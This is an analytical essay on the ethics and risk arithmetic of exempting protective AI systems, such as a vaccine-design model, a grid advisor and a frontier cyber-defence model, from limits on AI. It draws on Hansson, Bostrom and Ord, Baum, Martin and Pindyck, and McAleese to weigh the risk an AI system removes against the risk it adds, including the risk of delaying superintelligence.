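A protective system may endanger people who never agreed to it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, which holds unless something overrides it. He then considers five rules for what could override it, each meant to correct the previous one.

| Others may put a person at risk only if... | Hansson's assessment |
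|---|---|
| the benefit to anyone outweighs the risk | Lets some people gain by endangering others |
| the benefit to that person outweighs the risk | Would stop car traffic and almost all technology |
| she gains more than she risks, either directly or from a system in which several people run the same risk | Lets people exchange only risks of the same kind, such as driving for driving |
| the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Allows one class to gain greatly while another does the dangerous work for almost nothing |
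| that system is also fair to her | His own preliminary proposal |

He rejects actual consent as a general test because it would give everyone a veto. One person could stop a neighbour from heating a house with coal, the neighbour could stop that person from driving, and nobody could do much.

People who argue for a duty to build usually rely on the first rule, that the system would save more lives than it endangers. In Hansson's example of a gas leak in a chemical factory, the manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and 10 if the manager releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. If so, saving more lives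 doesn't by itself create a duty to impose a risk.

Hansson's last rule is easier to satisfy when the people at risk are also the people protected. This is largely true of the grid system (case B), since it protects the power supply of the same customers who would suffer if it failed. It is true of case A only if vaccines reach everyone whom a misused model could endanger, including people in poor countries. For the frontier model (case C), the vetted defenders and their customers gain most, but the model could harm anyone if it escaped control. Its developer could make the arrangement fairer by also using the model to repair software that people everywhere depend on.

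Hansson's right favours limits in one respect, because it protects people from risks that others impose and so gives nobody a claim against a natural pandemic. But it is difficult to apply. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right of this kind but meet notorious puzzles when they try to state precisely what it involves. For example, Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights, and Hansson thinks theories of rights have no principled answer. This makes it hard to say whether a tiny chance that case A helps a terrorist wrongs anyone.

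### The claim that slowing AI costs lives

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a much stronger claim in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. According to 404 Media, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventable deaths caused this way are "a form of murder". In a milder passage, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he wrote that AI "can save lives" if people let it.

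The milder claim is plausible. If a treatment arrives ten years late, people it would have saved die in the meantime. Sunstein makes the same complaint about slow drug approval. But 404 Media's writer thought Andreessen was fighting a strawman, and a writer for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The pacing proposals of 2026 don't single out medicine, but they would slow general-purpose models that medical researchers may also use.

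Fortune's writer also asked about the lives that AI could end. This objection still holds, because Andreessen counts the deaths from delay but not the deaths that delay might prevent. Also, not every slowdown delays something that saves lives. For example, a rule that stopped companies from releasing autonomous hacking agents might not affect vaccine research.

Calling these deaths murder is harder still to defend. A murderer normally intends to kill, whereas a regulator who accepts some deaths to prevent more does not. The accusation would also cover far too many people, including an investor who prevented a life-saving product from existing by funding a games company instead of a vaccine company. Hardly anyone would call this murder. Still, a regulator who blocked case A without checking how many people it might save would have acted at least negligently.

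### Testing for a bias towards the status quo

People may also oppose a protective system just because they are used to the risks they already face. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the better service at a higher price.

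Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse overall should say whether decreasing it would also make things worse. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. A quantity can usually take many values, few of which are better than the values near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of those few. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to enhancing human intelligence. They argued in part that smarter people might create new risks but also defend themselves better against pandemics, which resembles the case for protective AI.

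In case A, the relevant quantity is how much AI capability vaccine researchers have. We can ask someone who opposes the new model whether they would also take away the AI tools researchers already use. If so, they pass the test, because they aren't defending the status quo. Otherwise, they need a reason to stop at today's level. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons, such as the disruption a change would cause or a risk that outweighs the likely gain. An opponent could say that the new model could help much more with designing a pathogen than existing tools can. That would be a good reason if true, but they would need evidence for it.

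The test has less force against limits on frontier models. Amodei and others who favour pacing want companies to improve their models more slowly than they do now, so they are asking for a change. Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. A jump to superintelligence would be a very large change.

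A second version, the Double Reversal Test, takes account of the disadvantages of change. To apply it to case A, suppose a strain of bird flu mutates and makes a pandemic more likely, so governments use the vaccine model to bring the risk back down to its old level. Years later the strain dies out, and if governments keep the model, the risk will fall even lower. Few people would want to switch the model off to restore the old risk. Anyone who would keep the model then has a strong reason to use it now, without waiting for the flu.

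The test gives a different result for case C. Suppose attackers acquire a powerful new hacking tool, and a company gives defenders a frontier model to offset it. If the tool later stopped working, the company could quite reasonably take the model back, because someone might steal it or lose control of it. So the test supports case C only if the defenders' access is itself fairly safe. Bostrom and Ord also apply the test only to consequences and leave open whether some acts are wrong for other reasons, so it can't override a right like the one Hansson describes.

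### Who would have the duty?

States are the most obvious candidates for such a duty, because the law already requires many of them to protect life. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights as a duty to take reasonable steps against known dangers, as well as a ban on unlawful killing. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it held Turkey responsible after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people, because the authorities had failed to act on experts' warnings. It reached a similar verdict in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), where the authorities had neglected a town's mudslide defences and had not set up a warning system.

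These judgments support a duty to prepare for pandemics and long power failures, since both are foreseeable, but not a duty to use AI to do so. The court generally lets states choose their means and doesn't demand impossible or disproportionate efforts. A government could prepare for a pandemic with stockpiles of masks, early detection and conventional vaccine research, and protect its grid with spare transformers. It would come under pressure to build case A only if these measures left a serious danger that the model could reduce at a reasonable cost. The availability of other tools also limits the state's responsibility for restricting AI, because if those tools would have saved the same people, the restriction didn't cause their deaths.

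The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, recognises a narrower duty. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's due process clause doesn't generally require the state to protect people from private violence. Congress could still create a duty to build protective systems, but citizens would struggle to derive one from that clause.

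Companies have weaker obligations than states. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states have a duty to protect people's rights, while companies have a responsibility to respect them, which mainly means avoiding harm and addressing harm they have helped to cause. A biotechnology company that has never endangered anyone therefore has no general duty to develop case A.

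Jason Hanna describes someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. If she can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, Hanna thinks she must give the warning, because otherwise she will have killed somebody. By the same reasoning, an AI company that has already released a model useful to hackers has a special duty to help their likely victims, for instance by giving hospitals early access to a model that finds the same weaknesses.

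Hanna also thinks there are limits to what the poisoner may do to prevent the death. To deliver the warning, the poisoner may not drive over an innocent person lying in the road, even if five people are about to drink the tea. A company's duty to repair the damage from one model therefore doesn't entitle it to put other people in serious danger by training a more powerful one.

### When different people gain and lose

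The case for a duty is weaker when one group gets the protection and another bears the danger. Suppose a rich country builds the system in case A, keeps the vaccines for its own citizens, and lets criminals steal the model and use it against a poorer country. The system might still save many lives in total, but by Hansson's standard the people in the poorer country would have a legitimate complaint. The rich country could partly answer that complaint by sharing the vaccines and paying for security, and an exemption could require both.

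Comparing people alive now with future generations is harder. People alive now may die if protective AI is delayed. Human extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent all later generations from existing. How much worse the loss of those generations makes extinction depends on whether there is a moral reason to bring people with good lives into existence.

A person-affecting view holds that people should benefit those who already exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. Bostrom and Ord note that such a view gives no general reason to create happy people. Someone who holds it will still regard extinction as a terrible disaster for the billions who die, but won't count the loss of all the people who might have lived. They may therefore accept a somewhat higher risk from AI in return for earlier protection against disease.

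By contrast, a utilitarian who counts every possible future life would accept a very long delay to reduce existential risk. Bostrom once estimated that, on this view, a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This calculation supports strict limits only if they lower existential risk overall. Pandemics can also threaten future generations, so a utilitarian might support case A for the same reason they oppose case C.

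### What the arguments establish for each case

In case A, the state has a reason not to block the model, because blocking it would prevent other people from being saved. That reason is strong if access controls keep the model away from attackers and no other method would protect people as well. A duty to build or pay for the model would rest on the state's general duty to protect life, and would arise only if ordinary preparations were clearly inadequate. The state would also have to share the benefits with the people it put at risk.

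A duty is easiest to defend for case B. Power failures are foreseeable, the same customers receive most of the benefit and bear most of the risk, and a system that only advises engineers adds little danger. The duty would fall on the grid operator and on the government that supervises it. It would be a duty to keep the grid reliable, so it would require AI only if other methods were less effective or much more expensive.

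None of the arguments establishes a duty to train a new frontier model for case C. The state would be endangering people who hadn't consented and might gain little, and the reversal test doesn't clearly support such a duty. The argument for sharing an existing model is stronger, especially when its developer has helped to create the threat. That developer may have a duty to help defenders, provided it can do so without giving attackers the same help.

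## How can the risk removed be compared with the risk added?

Under several of the arguments about duty, a state could justify blocking a protective system only if the limit protected more people than it left exposed. Checking this means comparing two risks that differ in kind, in the evidence for them and often in who bears them. Researchers in health and environmental policy introduced a method for such comparisons, risk-risk tradeoff analysis, in the 1990s, and a few people have since tried to apply it to global catastrophes.

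### Target risks and countervailing risks

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, argued that American efforts to reduce risks to health and the environment kept creating new risks. In their terms, the target risk is the danger that a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger that the measure creates or increases. Esty's 1996 review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, summarises one of their case studies, on fuel-economy rules for cars. Efficient cars cost less to run, so people drive more. The rules raise the price of new cars, so people keep their old, less efficient ones for longer. Manufacturers also make cars smaller, and people in small cars are more likely to die in a crash.

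Graham and Wiener sort these side effects into four types, according to whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The table gives examples of how these types apply to an exemption.

| Type | Kind of harm | People harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | The grid system (case B) prevents some power failures, but a fault in its software causes others |
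| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The frontier model (case C) protects a country from cyberattacks, but its developer loses control of it there |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | The vaccine model (case A) protects a rich country from pandemics, but criminals use it to start one in a poorer country |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Case C protects the networks of its vetted users, but thieves use it to build weapons and attack people elsewhere |

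Offsets are the easiest to assess because a regulator can subtract the power failures a system causes from those it prevents. Substitutions require a common measure, such as deaths. Transfers raise Hansson's concern about fairness, because total harm may fall while one group suffers a large loss. Transformations involve both difficulties.

The labels "target risk" and "countervailing risk" depend on where the analysis starts. For a commission drafting a limit on AI, the target risk is a catastrophe caused by AI, and the lost protection against pandemics is a countervailing risk. For a health agency that wants to use case A, the pandemic is the target risk and the danger from AI is the countervailing risk. Both bodies are looking at the same facts and should reach the same answer, but they may not, because people tend to study the target risk more carefully. Here, "the risk removed" means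 the risk that an exemption would remove, and "the risk added" means the danger from misuse or loss of control that the exemption would create.

Graham and Wiener give several reasons why regulators neglect countervailing risks. The harm may fall outside the regulator's mandate, or on people who have no voice in the decision. Recent and visible problems attract more attention than slow ones, which is close to Sunstein's explanation for the appeal of strong precaution. Legislators also write narrow laws that can require an agency to consider only its own target. Esty found this diagnosis convincing but thought their main remedy, a call to treat the "whole patient", was too abstract to be useful. He preferred Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of experts with authority over several agencies. Without such a group, an AI regulator with no say over health policy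 would have trouble weighing case A.

The comparison depends on how likely and how severe each harm is, how many people it would affect, who they are, when it would happen and how good the evidence is. Sometimes one risk is clearly larger. Eating fish exposes people to small amounts of carcinogens, but for most people that risk is tiny compared with the risk of heart disease they avoid by eating less fat. Another chapter concludes that putting less chlorine in drinking water would prevent some cancers but probably cause much more harm through infectious disease.

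Graham and Wiener also look for "risk superior" options, which reduce overall risk by more than a measure designed only for the target risk. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) point to measures that make society more resilient, such as spare capacity in supply chains, food stockpiles and local food production. These help after a nuclear war, an asteroid collision or a pandemic, so society can invest in them without knowing exactly how large each risk is. They would achieve little against a superintelligence that killed everyone, but unlike case A they add no danger from AI. A regulator should therefore find out how much protection they can provide before deciding how much an exemption is worth.

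Many environmentalists distrusted this kind of analysis in the 1990s. Esty reports that they feared it would provide cover for deregulation, undervalue whatever is hard to measure, and favour groups that can afford scientists and lawyers. The last fear applies to exemptions because the company that asks for one usually knows the most about the system and can supply most of the numbers. Esty answers that officials make these tradeoffs anyway, and that lobbyists have more influence when nobody has to publish the reasoning. This is a good argument for publishing the estimates, but a developer's estimates may still be unreliable after they are published.

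### A study of nuclear explosives and asteroids

*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) applies the method to two global catastrophes. A nuclear explosion might deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, but a programme to prepare for this might make nuclear war or some other violent conflict more likely. Seth Baum examined whether the programme would lower or raise the total risk. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he directs, he names advanced AI as another case of the same problem, because it could reduce various risks and create new ones.

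His analysis covers the size of the asteroid risk, how much of it nuclear explosives would remove, how the explosives would affect violent conflict, and how those two effects compare.

Asteroid collisions are perhaps the best quantified global catastrophic risk, because the physics is simple, past collisions have left a long record, and astronomers have surveyed many asteroids. Even so, the estimates mostly concern physical effects. Baum and Barrett describe a detailed 2016 study by Reinhardt and colleagues that counts a collision as cataclysmic if it releases at least 200 megatons of energy. The study found that asteroids only 300 metres across could do this, whereas earlier studies had put the threshold at a kilometre. But nobody knows what a 200-megaton collision would do to human civilisation, either immediately or in the long run.

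For the second part, Baum assumed that governments would also use non-nuclear methods, so he didn't compare nuclear deflection with having no defence. Those methods are less controversial and may be the better choice for many missions, so nuclear explosives may be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare and very severe. Their effectiveness in those cases is also uncertain. Palmer (2025) notes that a test in space would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and that nuclear deflection may never be tested on a real asteroid.

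Baum didn't have enough data for the third part, which is how the programme might affect nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in violence. These depend on political events that are much harder to predict than an orbit, and he couldn't establish the direction of the effect. Nuclear weapons may increase the risk from war by making major wars more destructive, or reduce it by deterring countries from starting them, and researchers don't know which effect is larger.

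Baum therefore reached no firm conclusion about the balance. He judged that nuclear deflection would tend to increase the total risk, but said that he had low confidence in this and that later analysis might reach a different conclusion. Four years earlier, in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, he had sounded more favourable, writing that a stockpile reserved for this purpose "merits serious consideration" and that, at first glance, it shouldn't interfere with disarmament. In 2021 he revisited that point and found that a conflict with disarmament would matter only when the world had far fewer nuclear weapons than now, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*. The later work also considers treaty violations and damage to the taboo against nuclear weapons.

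Someone could also use any means of deflecting asteroids to steer a harmless one into Earth, a worry that Carl Sagan popularised in the 1990s. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that this is unlikely. An asteroid would be an indiscriminate weapon that works once and is hard to conceal, and being able to push one away doesn't necessarily mean being able to aim it. Even people who wanted to kill nearly everyone would have cheaper options. We could similarly ask whether a terrorist who obtained the vaccine model in case A could do anything with it that they couldn't do more easily without it.

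Baum's difficulties would be greater for a frontier model, since there is much less evidence about loss of control over AI than about asteroids. But the second part of his analysis produced a useful result without estimating the risk of war. He first asked what the less dangerous methods could not do, and this left far fewer cases in which the dangerous one could help.

### A calculation for the vaccine model

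The same step applies to case A. The numbers here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real risks.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 0.5% a year. A vaccine model that cuts this by 10%, to 0.45%, removes 0.05 percentage points of risk a year. The exemption may seem worthwhile as long as the model adds less risk than that each year.

That would be true only if the alternative were to do nothing. Suppose that tools the limit already permits, such as conventional vaccine research and smaller models, could cut the risk by 7%, to 0.465%. The exemption would then remove only 0.015 percentage points more than those tools, the difference between 0.465% and 0.45%. The added risk from misuse and from AI itself has to stay below that. If the model added 0.02 points, a regulator who compared it with doing nothing would approve it, although refusing it and using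 the permitted tools would be safer.

This calculation assumes that the model mostly duplicates what the other tools do, so that using them all together still cuts the risk by 10%. If the model worked against different pathogens, or at a different stage of an outbreak, it might remove 10% of the risk that the other tools leave. The gain would then be 10% of 0.465%, or about 0.047 points, three times as much. An applicant for an exemption therefore needs to show what the system adds to existing tools, and testing the system on its own can't show that.

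The limit should also be compared with the best permitted alternative. If access controls would prevent most of the misuse that a ban on case A would, only the remainder counts as a benefit of the ban.

A difference of 0.015 percentage points a year amounts to one catastrophe in about 6,700 years. Nobody could confirm that by waiting, so the estimate has to come from breaking the danger into steps. Baum and Barrett describe a fault tree for superintelligence that sets out what would have to go wrong. In the first branch, superintelligence must be physically possible, someone must build an initial AI that begins to improve itself, and attempts to contain it must fail. In the second, people must fail to give it safe goals, it must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it. The catastrophe happens only if all these conditions hold.

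A narrow vaccine model has no evident way to redesign itself into a superintelligence, so one of the conditions almost certainly fails, and nearly all of its added risk comes from people who might misuse it. Misuse would need a separate tree, with steps such as obtaining the model, designing a pathogen, producing it and releasing it. The conditions in the first tree are harder to rule out for Case C. Baum and Barrett admit that the numbers for superintelligence will often be uncertain, and they think much of the benefit comes from setting out the assumptions so others can examine them.

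### Severity, irreversibility and time

So far the calculation has treated every catastrophe as equally bad. Baum and Barrett discuss a formula that compares projects by dividing the fall in the probability of a global catastrophe by the cost of achieving it. They warn that the formula ignores differences in severity, which a complete analysis would include.

Suppose the exemption removes 0.015 points of risk from natural pandemics and adds 0.005 points of risk from pandemics that someone starts with the model's help. It reduces the total number of catastrophes, because it removes three times as much risk as it adds. But it increases the expected harm if the pandemics it adds would be, on average, more than three times as bad as the natural ones it prevents. The next table multiplies each chance by a severity weight, with an ordinary catastrophic pandemic counted as 1 and a permanent collapse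 of civilisation as 1,000.

| Assumption | Weighted risk removed | Weighted risk added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of pandemic are equally bad | 0.015 | 0.005 | Exempt |
| An engineered pandemic is five times as bad | 0.015 | 0.025 | Refuse |
| Either kind has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse | 0.165 | 0.055 | Exempt |
| The chance of permanent collapse is 1% for a natural pandemic and 5% for an engineered one | 0.165 | 0.255 | Refuse |

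The last two rows differ only in whether an engineered pandemic has a 1% or a 5% chance of causing permanent collapse, yet they lead to opposite conclusions. A regulator could not determine from past pandemics which figure is right. The weight of 1,000 is also a value judgement, and depends partly on how much people care about future generations.

In case C, the weights given to each kind of catastrophe can matter more than every other factor. If the frontier model cut the annual risk of a recoverable catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points, and extinction counted as 1,000 times worse, an added extinction risk of only one in 6.7 million a year would cancel the benefit. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system with that much precision.

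Catastrophes that AI doesn't cause may also be irreversible, even if some people survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it is much greater than the difference between losing 99% and losing nobody. Baum and Barrett object that this assumes the survivors would rebuild. They distinguish three outcomes of a global catastrophe: extinction, survival without recovery, and recovery. If the survivors never rebuilt, the long-term loss could be comparable to that from extinction. Any irreversible catastrophes among the risks that case A removes should therefore get the same weight as irreversible catastrophes caused by AI.

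The decision itself can also be irreversible. A regulator who refuses an exemption this year can grant it next year, with the loss of one year's protection. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Suppose open publication removes 0.015 points of risk a year for three years, until permitted tools catch up, but adds 0.002 points a year for thirty years, because criminals keep their copies. In the first year the model removes more than seven times as much risk as it adds, but over thirty years it removes 0.045 points and adds 0.06. If only vetted laboratories had access, the regulator could end that access once permitted tools were as good, though a stolen copy would remain dangerous.

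### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can choose the wrong set of policies if it applies these calculations separately to pandemics, power failures and AI, and acts wherever the benefit exceeds the cost.

One way to measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe is willingness to pay, meaning the largest share of its consumption that society would give up to avert it. In a simple example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date unless averted, and each would halve consumption. With a moderate degree of risk aversion, society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and at the future date, to avert either one. It would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because people who have already given up 40% are poorer and each further sacrifice hurts them more.

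Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worthwhile on its own, because its 40% benefit exceeds its cost. But once society has paid for the first, the second is worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than its 35% cost. Society therefore does best by averting only one catastrophe, although averting both is still better than averting neither.

In their full model, catastrophes arrive at random and each destroys a random share of consumption. Martin and Pindyck convert every project's benefit and cost into proportional changes in welfare, B and K, and find that "benefits add but costs multiply". The best set of projects is the one that makes this ratio largest:

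(1 + B₁ + B₂ + ...) / [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × ...]

If society is going to avert the first catastrophe anyway, the second is worth averting only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. Even choosing the best project first and then adding others can miss the best policy. In one example with three catastrophes, averting the first is best if society can avert only one, and averting all three is better than that, but the best policy is to avert only the second and third.

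Martin and Pindyck also applied rough figures to seven catastrophes: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. For each one, the benefit of averting it exceeded the cost of doing so. Even so, with moderate risk aversion it was best to avert only five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. With higher risk aversion, it was best to avert climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call the figures speculative and largely illustrative, so the list is not a sound basis for setting priorities.

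The argument doesn't hold if people have a fairly weak form of risk aversion that economists call log utility, because each catastrophe can then be judged alone. The ordinary rule also works when projects are few and small compared with the economy. Building case A would cost very little by comparison, so a government's existing spending on flood defences is no reason to reject it. A limit that slowed AI across the whole economy might cost enough for the argument to matter.

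They also found that, at ordinary levels of risk aversion, the danger from other catastrophes makes averting any particular one more valuable. In the two-catastrophe example, society would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe that was the only threat, but 40% if it also faced a second one. A high risk of pandemics is therefore a reason both to want case A and to value protection against AI more. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extended the model to include deaths and found that society should be willing to give up 10% or more of its annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

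Second, society would pay more than half as much to halve the chance of a catastrophe as to eliminate it. The first reductions are therefore the most valuable, and if permitted tools already provide them, the further reduction from an exempt system is worth less than a proportional share of the value of eliminating the risk.

Martin and Pindyck allow for a policy that lowers two risks together, such as nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. They don't work through a policy that lowers one risk and raises another, as an exemption may. But the value of one exemption can similarly depend on which others are granted. Suppose two companies each apply to run a vaccine model, and either model would remove 0.015 points of risk and add 0.005. Each application passes on its own. If both models protect against the same threats, approving both still removes only 0.015 points but adds 0.01, so the regulator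 should approve only one.

### Choosing when nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, experts don't know them, or disagree so much about how the danger arises that no single set of figures represents their views. Baum's question about nuclear weapons and war is an example. Three approaches to deep uncertainty can give different answers for the same exemption.

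Suppose a regulator can refuse case A, allow it under managed access, or let the developer publish it openly. Nobody knows how often people would misuse it, so the table gives the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic under three assumptions about misuse. The numbers are again illustrative, and every pandemic is counted as equally bad.

| | Misuse is rare | Misuse is occasional | Misuse is frequent |
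|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and use permitted tools | 0.465% | 0.465% | 0.465% |
| Allow under managed access | 0.454% | 0.456% | 0.467% |
| Allow open publication | 0.451% | 0.470% | 0.550% |

An expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A regulator who is 98% sure that misuse is rare, and divides the other 2% equally among the other possibilities, should allow open publication. If the regulator is only 90% sure, managed access is better. Refusal is the best choice only if frequent misuse is more than about 80% likely. The method always gives an answer, which is useful when someone has to decide. But the difference between 90% and 98% may be only a guess, and the answer doesn't show whether the probabilities came from guesses or from a century of data.

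A regulator using maximin, which compares only the worst cases, would refuse the exemption because 0.465% is lower than 0.467%. It seems excessive here to give up the better results under the other two assumptions to avoid a difference of 0.002 percentage points under the third.

Robust decision methods are ways to find an option that does acceptably well under many assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them. Here managed access comes within 0.003 points of the best option in every column. Refusal falls 0.014 points short when misuse is rare, and open publication falls 0.085 points short when misuse is frequent. The analyst then asks what would make the chosen option fail and tries to reduce that weakness. Managed access does worse than refusal only when misuse is frequent, so the regulator could monitor how people use the model and withdraw access if attempts at misuse passed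 an agreed level.

Martin and Pindyck similarly recommend solving their model for a range of values to learn which assumptions matter most. When they varied society's aversion to risk and its concern for the future, the best set of projects changed repeatedly, but it included averting the deadly virus in every result they reported. This makes the case for protection against pandemics less dependent on contested values. However, they didn't vary the likelihood of the virus or the cost of stopping it there, and the virus project involved no danger from AI.

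Robust methods also require judgement about which assumptions to include and what counts as doing acceptably well. That may be manageable in case B, because engineers understand most of the ways a power grid can fail. In case C, extinction could follow from losing control of the model or from not having the model when someone else's AI attacks, so an analyst who includes both scenarios will find no robust option. The regulator then has to decide how plausible each scenario is or look for a different option, such as giving defenders a less capable model.

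## Would delaying advanced AI raise or lower total catastrophic risk?

The broadest requested exemption would cover frontier development itself, on the grounds that a limit would prolong people's exposure to dangers that superintelligent AI could remove. Andreessen's complaint that delay causes deaths is a separate argument, because a delay could cause many deaths and still make a catastrophe less likely.

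### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, applies the distinction to the timing of AI. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. For example, the longer countries keep nuclear weapons, the greater the total chance that they will fight a nuclear war. A transition risk, which McAleese calls a step risk, comes from making a change and depends on how people make it. The main example is the creation of the first superintelligence. In McAleese's account, total risk stops growing after that, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI prevents any others.

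Delay therefore adds years of state risk, but it may lower the transition risk if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

Some dangers have features of both. McAleese counts synthetic biology as a transition risk because the danger rises sharply when the technology arrives. But if small laboratories could then make deadly pathogens, the danger would last as long as the technology remained available.

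### Launching now, later or never

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, discusses technologies that would greatly improve human life if they worked but might end civilisation if they failed, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is capable across a wide range of domains. Baum asks whether humanity should launch an AGI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if, without it, humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Launching would give humanity a 50% chance of survival, compared with 40% if it never launched.

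Baum thinks launching AGI could be right in desperate circumstances, but that doing without it could also be right, depending on the details. In the same article, he suggests that if civilisation could survive global warming but not a sudden failure of solar geoengineering, it may be best to forgo the technology, however painful the warming becomes. He also points out that neither decision has to be made immediately.

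This last point changes the answer to Baum's example, because launching AGI later may be better than launching it now or never. Baum gives no period for the 60% risk. If it were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 0.9% a year, and humanity would have a 91% chance of surviving the next ten years. Waiting ten years would then be safer than launching now if it cut the AGI risk from 50% to below about 45%.

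The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let b be the background risk, meaning the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. Let a(t) be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if people launch it after waiting t years. Assume for now that a successful launch removes all background risk. Humanity then has to survive the wait and also the launch, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is:

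(1 − b)^t × (1 − a(t))

If people launch AI immediately, the chance is 1 − a(0). Delay is safer when the first quantity is larger than the second, which means:

a(t) < 1 − (1 − a(0)) / (1 − b)^t

Suppose that AI risk is 10% today and background risk is 0.1% a year. The chance of avoiding a background catastrophe during a ten-year delay is 0.999^10, or about 99%. Dividing the 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe today by this gives 90.9%, so the delay lowers total risk if AI risk falls below about 9.1%. If background risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through the delay is only 90.4%, and AI risk has to fall below about 0.5%. If background risk is higher than about 1.05% a year, a ten-year delay raises total risk even if AI becomes perfectly safe.

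The table shows how low AI risk must be at the end of a delay for the delay to have been worthwhile.

| Background risk per year | AI risk 10% now, wait 10 years | AI risk 10% now, wait 50 years | AI risk 50% now, wait 10 years | AI risk 50% now, wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | just under 10% | 9.9% | just under 50% | 49.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | impossible | 44.7% | 17.4% |

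The rule can also be applied one year at a time. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk for that year. If AI risk is 10% and background risk is 0.1%, AI risk has to fall by more than about 0.09 percentage points during the year. Bostrom attributes this version of the rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

### Estimates of the two risks

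Experts disagree widely about AI risk. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that McAleese dates to 2014, Müller and Bostrom asked experts to assume that machines would one day do most jobs as well as a typical human. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. The two more theoretical groups averaged 18% and 24%, while the two more technical groups averaged 6% and 8%. McAleese cites another survey in which the median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. It uses 15% for its own calculations and warns that such studies are very uncertain.

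The rule depends on the risk of launching superintelligence today, which none of these figures quite measures. A respondent who says 10% may expect decades of safety research first. McAleese notes that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, about 10% for this century, allowed for serious efforts to reduce it. McAleese guessed that the risk would be 50% for a launch in 2022 and would fall by about one percentage point with each further year of research.

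For background risk, McAleese uses the estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020):

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate per century, as McAleese reports it |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
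| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |

The first five rows list state risks, which total about 0.003% a year. By McAleese's figures, a year's delay would reduce AI risk by about 300 times as much as it would increase state risk. He concludes that if these five were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without building up much risk.

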